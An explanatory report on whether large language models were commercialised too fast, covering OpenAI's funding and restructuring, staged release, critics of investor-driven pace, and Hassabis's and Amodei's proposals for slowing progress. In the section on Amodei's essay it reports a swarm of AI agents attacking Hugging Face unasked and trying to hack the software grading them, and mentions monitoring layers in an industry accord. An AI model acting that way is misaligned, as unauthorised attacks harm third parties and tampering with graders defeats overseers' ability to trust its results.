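# Were Large Language Models Commercialised Too Fast?

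## How language models became commercial products

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. Until late 2022, most people who used such models did so through other software. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI, a San Francisco company that began as a research laboratory, released one as a free chat website called ChatGPT. It had a million users within five days and more than a billion monthly users by June 2026, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025, updated 2026).

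Commercialisation here means turning research systems into products that a company sells, or gives away, to win revenue, users or investment. Critics argue that investors, rivalry and the need for revenue pushed language models into mass-market products before research had made them dependable, and that a slower path would have served people better. Some of these critics think the technology is too weak for the jobs companies sell it for, while others think it is powerful enough to be dangerous. Defenders of early release answer that developers discover a system's faults mainly by letting people use it.

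### What the models are and why they cost so much

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, shows the basic method. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages only to predict the next word from all the words before it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model could answer questions, summarise and translate to some degree without training for any of those tasks, because ordinary web text contains examples of people doing them. It also made factual errors, such as describing fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics it produced reasonable samples only about half the time.

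That generality makes a language model harder to test than a system built for a single kind of task, because its maker cannot list in advance what people will ask of it. Being good at prediction also does not make a model convenient to use. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) described how OpenAI struggled to get GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, to produce what users wanted. ChatGPT came out of a team's attempt to solve this problem with reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial, error and reward. The team chose a chatbot as the test bed because conversation supplies constant feedback.

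Training is expensive because it consists of an enormous number of small corrections. For each one, specialised chips run a stretch of text through the network, compare its prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjust the parameters slightly. The cost grows with the size of the network and the amount of text, and developers have kept increasing both. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most demanding training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or roughly eightyfold in five years. For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, estimates that the most expensive run of mid-2026 cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

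Those figures cover only the final training run. Before that, a developer also pays for experiments, machine-generated training data and models that are never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind released models. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese firms, where final runs accounted for 12 and 23 per cent of research computing spending.

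Most software costs almost nothing to serve to one more user, but a trained language model uses more computing time for every answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion.

### From donations to investors

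OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no products, and said it wanted to work without needing a financial return. Its founding donors pledged $1 billion, but according to Kahn only a fraction arrived. OpenAI (2024) put its cash donations at $137 million, plus credits and discounts from cloud companies. By 2019 it thought it would need roughly $10 billion, about seventy times those cash donations. Fortune (2019) pointed out that many rival corporate laboratories belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for computing. Elon Musk, the largest early donor, had meanwhile cut back his commitment.

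In March 2019 the laboratory therefore created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the non-profit's control. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI (2019) said it was working "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to put off working out how to earn a return until it had built safe artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

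Fifteen months later OpenAI had a product on the market. In its 2024 account, the company says it had to show that the technology could earn money before it could raise more capital, "so we built our first product". Few statements from inside the industry connect a launch so directly to the need for funds. However, in December 2024 OpenAI was arguing for a structure that investors would like better, so it had reason to stress its need for capital. The product was also small and closely supervised, very different from a chatbot open to everybody.

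In 2024 OpenAI wanted to give a for-profit company control of its operations and leave the non-profit as a wealthy charity with shares. After nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it adopted a compromise on 28 October 2025, which The Decoder described as a hybrid in place of a full split. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and staff and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. All shareholders now own ordinary stock, so their returns are no longer capped.

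The extent of the Foundation's control is debatable. All but one of its directors initially also sat on the company's board, and the University of Western Australia's commentary on the case, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, called OpenAI in practice "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". The courts have not settled the matter. Musk sued over the conversion, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had filed too late and the judge dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The following month OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing.

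### How laboratories released models before ChatGPT

Language models were in commercial use well before 2022. In October 2019 Google began using BERT, a model it had published the year before, to rank results in its search engine. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* said that BERT would help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. BERT was better at interpreting small words such as "to". For a query about whether a Brazilian traveller to the USA needed a visa, the older system returned pages for Americans going to Brazil, while BERT recognised the direction of travel. It still made mistakes, such as suggesting a community called South Nebraska when asked which state lies south of Nebraska. But BERT ranked pages that other people had written, so an error usually meant a poor link, and Google could test it against the old system before launch.

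OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version of GPT-2, a model that generates text, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing. It then released larger versions one at a time and studied the effects after each, an approach it called staged release. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019), the purpose was to allow time between releases to weigh risks and benefits. In this report, staged release also covers opening a single model to progressively larger groups of users, with a check before each expansion.

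OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 after nine months. During the staged release, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down 6.72, so withholding the largest version offered little extra protection. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make the model produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. At least two other groups had also held back large models that year, but others had not, and by November models larger than GPT-2 were already public. OpenAI completed the staged release anyway, to give the field a worked example. It was able to do this because it had no product to sell in 2019 and no customers waiting.

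In June 2020, OpenAI tried to earn money from GPT-3 while keeping control of it. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received text back through an interface known as an API, at first in a private trial, and the model itself was not published. Each product built on GPT-3 had to pass a review before going live. The review covered how open-ended the product was, who would use it and how its builder would handle misuse, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who broke the rules. OpenAI (2020) said it was selling access because it needed the funding and wanted to see what went wrong when people used such systems in the real world. By September it had received tens of thousands of applications for access and had licensed the model to Microsoft.

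GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing program code, followed a similar course with Copilot, which suggests lines of code as a programmer types. It opened a "technical preview" with a limited number of places in June 2021 (GitHub, 2021). A year later, it put Copilot on general sale at $10 a month. By then, more than 1.2 million developers had tried it, according to Silicon Republic's *GitHub's code-writing AI is now available for all developers* (2022). The preview was large, but its users were programmers, who could run the code and see whether it worked.

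Google went slowest with its chatbot. The fullest account is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which draws on current and former employees. Two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, worked on a chatbot called Meena, later LaMDA, and pressed for years to let outsiders use it. Managers refused a limited release of Meena, saying it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google showed the public two prerecorded conversations with LaMDA in 2021, and considered a release in 2022 but decided against it. The researchers had left by then to found their own company. Google did not begin letting small groups of American users try its experimental models through an app until August 2022.

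Google had other reasons to wait besides safety. The same employees said that executives feared for the company's reputation and for the search advertising that brought in most of its revenue. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff after ChatGPT appeared that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", as Entrepreneur reported. Commercial interest can therefore delay a release when a company has a profitable business to protect, while a laboratory that depends on investors' money has more to gain from going first.

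### The industry in late 2026

Four years after ChatGPT's launch, the sums involved are far larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion to build and equip. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and was still losing money when it filed for an IPO in June (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

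### What the argument claims

"Too fast" is a comparison, and the charge against the industry bundles together three claims that need different comparisons and different evidence.

The causal claim is that commercial pressure led laboratories to release models earlier than they would have without investors to satisfy or rivals to beat. OpenAI's account of its 2020 product supports this claim, but Google's handling of LaMDA shows that it does not hold for every firm at every time.

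The claim about **value** is that the haste did more harm than good. It compares the harms and benefits of releasing the models early with those of releasing them later. The public could have been better off with early release even if commercial pressure set the dates. The worry about weak technology and the worry about strong technology also differ here, because they predict different harms and a delay would not address both in the same way.

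The claim about an **alternative** is that somebody could have moved more slowly from research to tool, by first understanding a system, then testing it, then allowing limited use before wide use. One laboratory took such steps with GPT-2 when it had no product to sell, but this does not show that several competing companies could have done so together. If they could not, the haste may have been harmful even though no single firm could have prevented it.

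Critics and companies use the word "sustainable" loosely, in three senses. A path is financially sustainable if revenue will eventually cover the costs or investors will go on covering the difference. OpenAI meant this in 2024 when it spoke of making its non-profit sustainable. A path is environmentally sustainable if power grids, water supplies and the climate can bear the load. The financial and environmental answers can differ widely. Energy made up only 2 to 6 per cent of the development costs that Cottier and colleagues studied, so a developer could double its electricity use with little effect on its training budget. A path is socially sustainable if schools, workplaces, courts and public debate can absorb the technology without lasting damage, and people go on accepting it. The Gradient's 2019 essay *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* used the word in this sense when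 it defended the decision to hold GPT-2 back and described attention to impact and misuse as "the only sustainable path to progress in AI research".

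## The critics' case that investors set the pace

The best-known critics of the industry's pace study who pays for AI and who profits from it. They compare the actual pace with the one that public or patient funding would have allowed. Their combined argument is that large models need vast capital, which investors supply only if they expect huge returns. Products with many users sustain that expectation, so companies release products before they are dependable, and the public suffers when those products fail. No single author defends every step of this argument, and some steps are much better supported than others.

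### Capital and the story told to investors

Hardly anyone disputes that large language models need a great deal of money. By 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter regulation of large technology companies, had concluded that only a handful of companies could afford to build the models.

In *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI since 2019, argues that the expense was a choice. She reports that GPT-4 was by one measure over fifteen thousand times larger than GPT-1, released five years earlier. OpenAI based that growth on what it called scaling laws. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) explains that, under these laws, a model improves predictably as its developer increases the training data, the computing power and the number of parameters. A company that believes this can get a better model by spending more on all three,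 and Hao thinks OpenAI's success with the method set the rules for everyone else.

Hao argues that the idea of artificial general intelligence persuades investors to pay. She calls it "largely rhetorical" and an excuse for seeking more wealth and power. She points out that in September 2024, just as doubts about the value of the existing products were growing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that superintelligence might arrive within "a few thousand days".

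Fletcher and Khan (2026) report in *Pathways to AGI* that, according to leaked documents, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's technology would have to generate $100 billion in profits before anyone could declare general intelligence achieved. Microsoft would have no right to benefit from what came after that point. The agreement shows that investors' terms can be closely tied to a research goal, but it is poor evidence of haste. Fletcher and Khan think the clause may have given the partners an incentive to postpone the declaration.

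Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and digital rights activist, focuses more on the shareholders of companies that already dominate their markets. In *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"*, he says that monopolists are desperate to convince investors they can still grow. He explains in Democracy Now!'s *How to Think About AI* that investors pay more for a company whose income will rise next year than for one that has stopped growing. His example is Google, which has about 90 per cent of the search market and cannot grow much there. If investors revalued it as a mature business, its share price would fall, its executives would lose much of their wealth, and it could no longer attract staff by offering them shares. Doctorow concludes that such a company has to have "stories about growth".

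In a reply published with Morozov's Boston Review essay *The AI We Deserve* (2024), the writer Edward Ongweso Jr. notes that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together outspent venture capitalists two to one on AI start-ups in 2023. An argument about venture capital alone would therefore leave out much of the money.

Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), summarises the story as saying that AI will do your job, and your boss will keep half your salary and give the other half to the AI company. His example is a hospital whose ten radiologists cost $3 million a year. The hospital could keep all ten and pay $1 million for software that occasionally asks a radiologist to recheck a scan, which would improve care but increase spending. In his account, the sale that justifies the investment is one where the hospital dismisses nine radiologists, saves $2.7 million and shares the saving with the AI company.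 The tenth quickly approves the software's reports and takes the blame when the software misses a tumour. If Doctorow is right, investors influence what kind of product a company builds as well as when it launches.

### From the story to the launch

The musician Brian Eno, who also replied to Morozov, argues most directly that seeking profit makes companies rush. He writes that a company run for profit must bring its product to market "as fast as possible, even if that means cutting corners" on understanding its social effects. However, he is reasoning from social media and offers no evidence about the launch of any language model.

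The AI Now Institute complained in 2023 of the "frenzied speed of rollout", but its more useful criticism was about secrecy. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Outside researchers therefore could not reproduce its results. If research were turned into tools more slowly, they would be able to do such checks before the tools were widely used.

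In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work at Google, see one pattern in most of the harm: "someone oversold an automated system", people believed the claims, and somebody got hurt. Their examples include Galactica, a language model trained on scientific text, which Meta promoted in November 2022 as able to summarise papers and solve mathematical problems. Scientists shared examples of its fabricated citations during the public demonstration, which lasted three days. The following year an American lawyer filed a brief that relied on precedents ChatGPT had invented, and the court fined him. A professor at Texas A&M University asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, believed it when it said yes, and gave the whole class incomplete grades.

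These are real failures of early products. But much of Bender and Hanna's other evidence concerns different technology, including Tesla's driving software, facial recognition and the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. The grading algorithm came from a public exam regulator, which had no investors. These cases support a general warning about overselling automation, but they do little to explain why language models reached the public when they did. Even Galactica only loosely fits the argument about investors, because it was a free demonstration from a company that was already very profitable.

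Some AI researchers made a related charge in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's launch. They argued that failures followed from the builders' decisions and that companies should answer for them. One of their examples was Google's search engine, which used BERT. Asked how to handle a seizure, it had returned advice to hold the person down and put something in their mouth, which is dangerous and the opposite of what doctors recommend. The researchers thought a system that failed the people it was most likely to harm was not ready for widespread release. They considered it crucial for many different people to probe a model with many kinds of question, but they objected to companies launching first and leaving unpaid outsiders, often junior scholars from the affected groups, to find the faults.

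Hao examines harms much further from the user. Deck recounts Hao's interview with Mophat Okinyi, who in 2021 worked in Nairobi for a contractor helping to train OpenAI's content filters. He had to review 15,000 pieces of text a month, much of it describing sexual violence, for less than $13 a day, and he became depressed. In Uruguay, Hao met a scholar who had sued the environment ministry to learn how much water a planned Google data centre would use. He won in 2023, a year of drought and mass protests.

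These harms did not obviously result from going too fast. Okinyi did his work before ChatGPT was public, and its purpose was to make the product safer. A company that moved more slowly would have needed the same filtering, possibly more. Better pay and psychological support would have answered the complaint without changing the launch date. His case is good evidence that building large models harmed people with little bargaining power, but much weaker evidence that companies moved too fast.

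### Industry's hold on research

Critics also argue that commercial pressure starts well before any launch, because companies now decide what researchers work on. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* sets out the standard figures, which come from a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson.

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
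|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs taking jobs | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences (at least one industry co-author) | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Best results on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Universities were still publishing heavily, and in 2020 most conference papers had no industry author. But academics had lost the means to build systems of the size that set records. In 2021, industry's models tested on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, were on average 29 times larger than those from universities. Canada's national computing platform could meet only a fifth of academic demand for the necessary chips. American federal agencies spent or planned to spend $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, roughly what Google had spent in 2019 on just one of its laboratories,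 the British-based DeepMind.

All of this predates the chatbot boom, and more recent spending suggests the gap in computing has widened since. Brookings describes a $2.6 billion, six-year American plan to give academics shared computing and data. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at more than three times that amount.

Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who lead the AI Now Institute, argued in their reply to Morozov that this dominance lets companies control the field's direction. Companies set the benchmarks, so they decide what counts as progress even in basic research, and they steer the field towards general intelligence because that goal justifies enormous investment. West and Kak add that companies suppress critical research once it threatens profits. Critics most often cite the case of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell,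 who led Google's ethical AI team. According to the AI Now Institute, Google forced them out over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Hao writes that when Baidu, the Chinese search company, rushed to build a rival to ChatGPT, staff using AI to look for new drugs had to stop and hand over their chips.

The short path from laboratory to product also has a less sinister explanation. Brookings notes that in AI, unlike in most technologies, basic and applied research overlap. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, as basic research in 2017, and companies put it into their own models almost immediately. A new drug candidate needs years of work before anyone can sell it, whereas a better network design can go straight into the next model. That would shorten the path under any system of funding. Industry had also built up most of its lead before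 ChatGPT existed, so the market for chatbots cannot have caused it. The concentration of talent and computing in industry made the later race possible.

### If the technology works

Some versions of the critique assume that language models are not much good. Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con*, call artificial intelligence "a con" and "a marketing term", and Publishers Weekly quotes their view that the AI project "has always been more fantasy than reality". They do accept some well-tested uses of machine learning, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan need attention. But if general-purpose chatbots are a con, it is odd to object that companies released them too early, because more years in the laboratory would not have helped and the sensible advice would have been never to release them.

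Bender and Hanna finished the book in late 2024, when evidence was already mounting against its premise. In *Trust Issues*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) listed scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of scientific reasoning. ChatGPT's original model got about 30 per cent. Less than two years later, OpenAI's o1 reached 78 per cent, above the level of experts with doctorates. Morozov, himself a critic of the industry, wrote that same winter that the people who had delighted in explaining why AI would never succeed seemed to be in crisis. Although he cannot write code, he had used ChatGPT to build a language-learning app in an afternoon. The app produced sixty personalised stories with audio, in six languages, in fifteen minutes.

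By late 2026, the claim that the technology hardly works is wrong about frontier models, which do skilled work, above all in programming. Fletcher and Khan report that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has compared Claude with her company's best engineers. Miessler makes this objection in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, attributing Doctorow's conclusions to a "weak understanding of where AI is now".

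The critics can still argue from a more modest premise, that a model may be very capable but not dependable enough for a particular job. Fletcher and Khan point out that a system can beat people at well-specified tasks and remain brittle when goals conflict or information is missing. A company that sells a model for a job before anyone has checked that it is dependable enough has released it too soon. The complaint about the lawyer's invented precedents is of this kind. More time could address it, so it fits the argument about pace better than the idea of a con does.

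Doctorow wavers on how much the technology's abilities matter. Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026), in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, present his argument as mainly about the investment bubble and new ways of organising work, and only secondarily about what the technology can do. Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026) likewise reports that he calls worrying about whether AI can do your job a blind alley. But Jacobin's introduction also attributes to him the view that the systems "can't actually do what their salesmen promise", and he told Democracy Now! that employers would replace well-paid workers with "substandard algorithms".

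The difference matters in Doctorow's hospital example. If the software misses tumours, patients die and the investors were misled. If it reads scans as well as the radiologists did, patients are safe and the investors were right, but nine people have lost their jobs. Doctorow's question about who gains and who loses applies in both cases, while his forecast of bad products applies only in the first. He also claims that managers are forcing AI on reluctant workers, whereas workers demanded the web in the 1990s. That account is incomplete, because ChatGPT won its first users without employers' help.

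Schneier and Sanders think the corporate models are good and improving fast, so their case does not depend on doubts about the technology. They object that a few companies decide in secret what data to train on, which values the models embody and what questions they may answer, and that people cannot trust assistants built that way. This worry grows as the models improve. Morozov's own objection does not depend on such doubts either. He argues that a company paid by the query has no reason to encourage people to reuse answers that others have already received, even where that would save energy and money.

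Hao stands somewhere in between. She supports her doubts about economic value with surveys from 2024, including one in which 77 per cent of employees using AI tools said the tools added to their workload. Those employees were using much weaker models than today's. Her arguments about low-paid data workers, concentrated ownership and neglected lines of research hold up however capable the models are.

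### Is capitalism the explanation?

The critics' own histories describe plenty of haste without investors. Bender and Hanna describe how AI's American founders won military funding in the 1950s by making huge claims with little evidence and invoking the contest with the Soviet Union. Bender told KQED that the label "artificial intelligence" has brought in research grants, then defence money, and now venture capital. In a passage that Morozov quotes, John McCarthy, who coined the term, says AI "would have developed much more slowly" if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and other scientists to pay for it. The military barely consulted such scientists, so public funding let the field develop faster.

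Public funders have also bet on sheer scale. West and Kak recall the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Reagan administration programme that the government abandoned when it realised that success would require endless increases in computing power and data.

Conviction and ambition can push a laboratory as hard as money can. In IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, Hao describes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that a large enough neural network with enough data would eventually develop humanlike intelligence. Altman, by contrast, saw scaling up as the fastest route to dominance. A laboratory led by Sutskever alone and funded by a generous public grant would still have wanted bigger models quickly. According to Big Think's interview with Hao, OpenAI wanted to beat its competitors from its founding, when it had no shareholders.

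Investors have not always insisted on a product. Bender and Hanna describe a December 2012 auction in which Google paid $44 million for a company belonging to the researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. The company had no product and an almost empty website, only a paper showing their success with deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Microsoft also first invested in OpenAI before there was anything to sell. But Microsoft announced its far larger commitment of $10 billion in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. The timing fits the critics' account, though a single deal cannot prove that the users attracted the money.

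Hao regards talk of an arms race as cover for what the companies want to do anyway. Even if the rivalry between states is real, it explains only part of the haste. A defence ministry can use a powerful model without offering it to the public, and a scientist can win priority by publishing a paper. Neither needs a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Companies that sell subscriptions or have to show investors growth do need one, so the critics' argument explains mass release more convincingly than the speed of research. "Capitalism" is too broad a name for the cause, since Google had shareholders during the years it kept LaMDA from the public.

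## The developers' case for more time in the laboratory

Some developers of large language models also think the industry has moved too fast. Unlike Bender and Hanna, they have no doubt that the technology works, and they worry about its power. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, regrets that AI left the laboratory so early. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants companies to slow the improvement of their models now. These positions overlap, but a company could act on one without the other.

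### Hassabis's slower path

Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that, if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". The video journalist Cleo Abram read him the remark in an April 2026 interview, transcribed by Versolexis, and he described what he had wanted instead.

He would have preferred the best scientists to work together towards artificial general intelligence in "a kind of CERN-like effort", making sure they understood each step. (CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly.) He thought this might take "maybe a decade or even two decades longer", a reasonable delay for what may be the most transformative technology in history.

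The public would still have benefited in the meantime, because Hassabis would have used the same general methods to build narrow systems, each for one kind of task. He would have modelled them on AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding a single shape with X-rays could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2021 his team was planning a service where scientists would submit proteins one at a time, when he worked out that AlphaFold could predict the shapes of all 200 million known proteins within a year. DeepMind did that and put the results in a free database. More than three million scientists now use AlphaFold.

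AlphaFold suits this path unusually well. An experiment can confirm a protein's shape, and researchers who use the software to design a drug still test the compound before giving it to anyone. A chatbot's maker has no comparable way to check most of its answers. Narrow systems can also be slow to produce benefits. Hassabis says a drug takes about ten years to develop on average, and only about 10 per cent of candidates get through the clinical stages. Five years after that meeting, some drugs developed using AlphaFold were in trials. Keeping chatbots in the laboratory would not have shortened those trials, so the cancer cure is best read as an illustration of his priorities.

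Hassabis regards commercial pressure as mostly a result of ChatGPT's early release, whereas the critics treat it as the cause. He and his colleagues had thought language might require as many as three more breakthroughs, but the transformer and some reinforcement learning were enough. Several laboratories were experimenting with such systems when OpenAI scaled one up and released it, and he believes nobody foresaw how popular it would be. Developers were so conscious of their models' flaws that they overlooked the uses people would find for the models. The "ferocious commercial pressure race" that he complains of came afterwards, and the rivalry between the United States and China added to it.

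He also concedes that the path the industry took has three benefits. Progress is faster, which helps the good uses too. The public can use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, so people learn what AI can do and society adjusts gradually instead of meeting general intelligence all at once. Millions of users also find faults that no amount of in-house testing would reveal.

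Hassabis's last concession raises a problem for his own plan. If some faults appear only in mass use, a chatbot would still have reached the public with them after another ten years in the laboratory. He could reply that scientists who understood every step would have met fewer surprises, but no laboratory yet understands a large model that thoroughly.

His regret also suits his employer, which had a chatbot of its own before ChatGPT and a search business to protect. But he says he had this plan in mind when he started out decades ago. The race's harm to science at Google is harder to judge. Hassabis named no project that the company dropped to make room for Gemini, its family of language models. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold, has 18 or 19 drug programmes under way. Hao's report that Baidu took chips away from its drug researchers is better evidence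 of that kind of harm.

### Amodei's case for slowing down now

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September 2026, calls for pacing, which means slowing gains in capability, without stopping research, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about how much caution the technology needs.

One argument was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

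His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and they also tried to hack the software that graded their performance. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

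Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, whereas he believes a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
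2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need government support, since some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

He ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, and a full pause the hardest. He argued for the speed limit on the grounds that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, much as Cold War treaties capped missiles without removing either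 side's deterrent.

### Endorsements and the White House accord

Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft backed Amodei's proposal within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of them their chips, had come out against a slowdown two days earlier, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. He said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that pacing was worth it. He also put off OpenAI's stock-market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Postponing a listing spares a company some scrutiny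 from shareholders, but the company still needs capital.

President Trump resisted any slowdown that might end the United States' lead over China. On 29 September he and senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

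None of these layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, which may be why Huang could sign. The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed it but said it was only "a start".

### What Anthropic did, and how much time it buys

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed five principles for American legislation and listed what Anthropic would do before any law existed.

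Under his proposals, a frontier company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or even internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Once a model reached certain levels of capability, the company could not develop it further without matching gains in safety and security.

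Anthropic's own measures are milder. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the main initial stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

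Forecasters have estimated how much time such measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The gain is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) describe a similar weakness in waiting periods. During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose capping the share of its computing that a company may spend on making models more capable.

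| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
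| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year | Rapid self-improvement | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean wrote for the project, so these figures are not independent. Lifland also stresses how uncertain his figures are. But modest errors would not close the gap between a few days and the "year or two" that Amodei wants.

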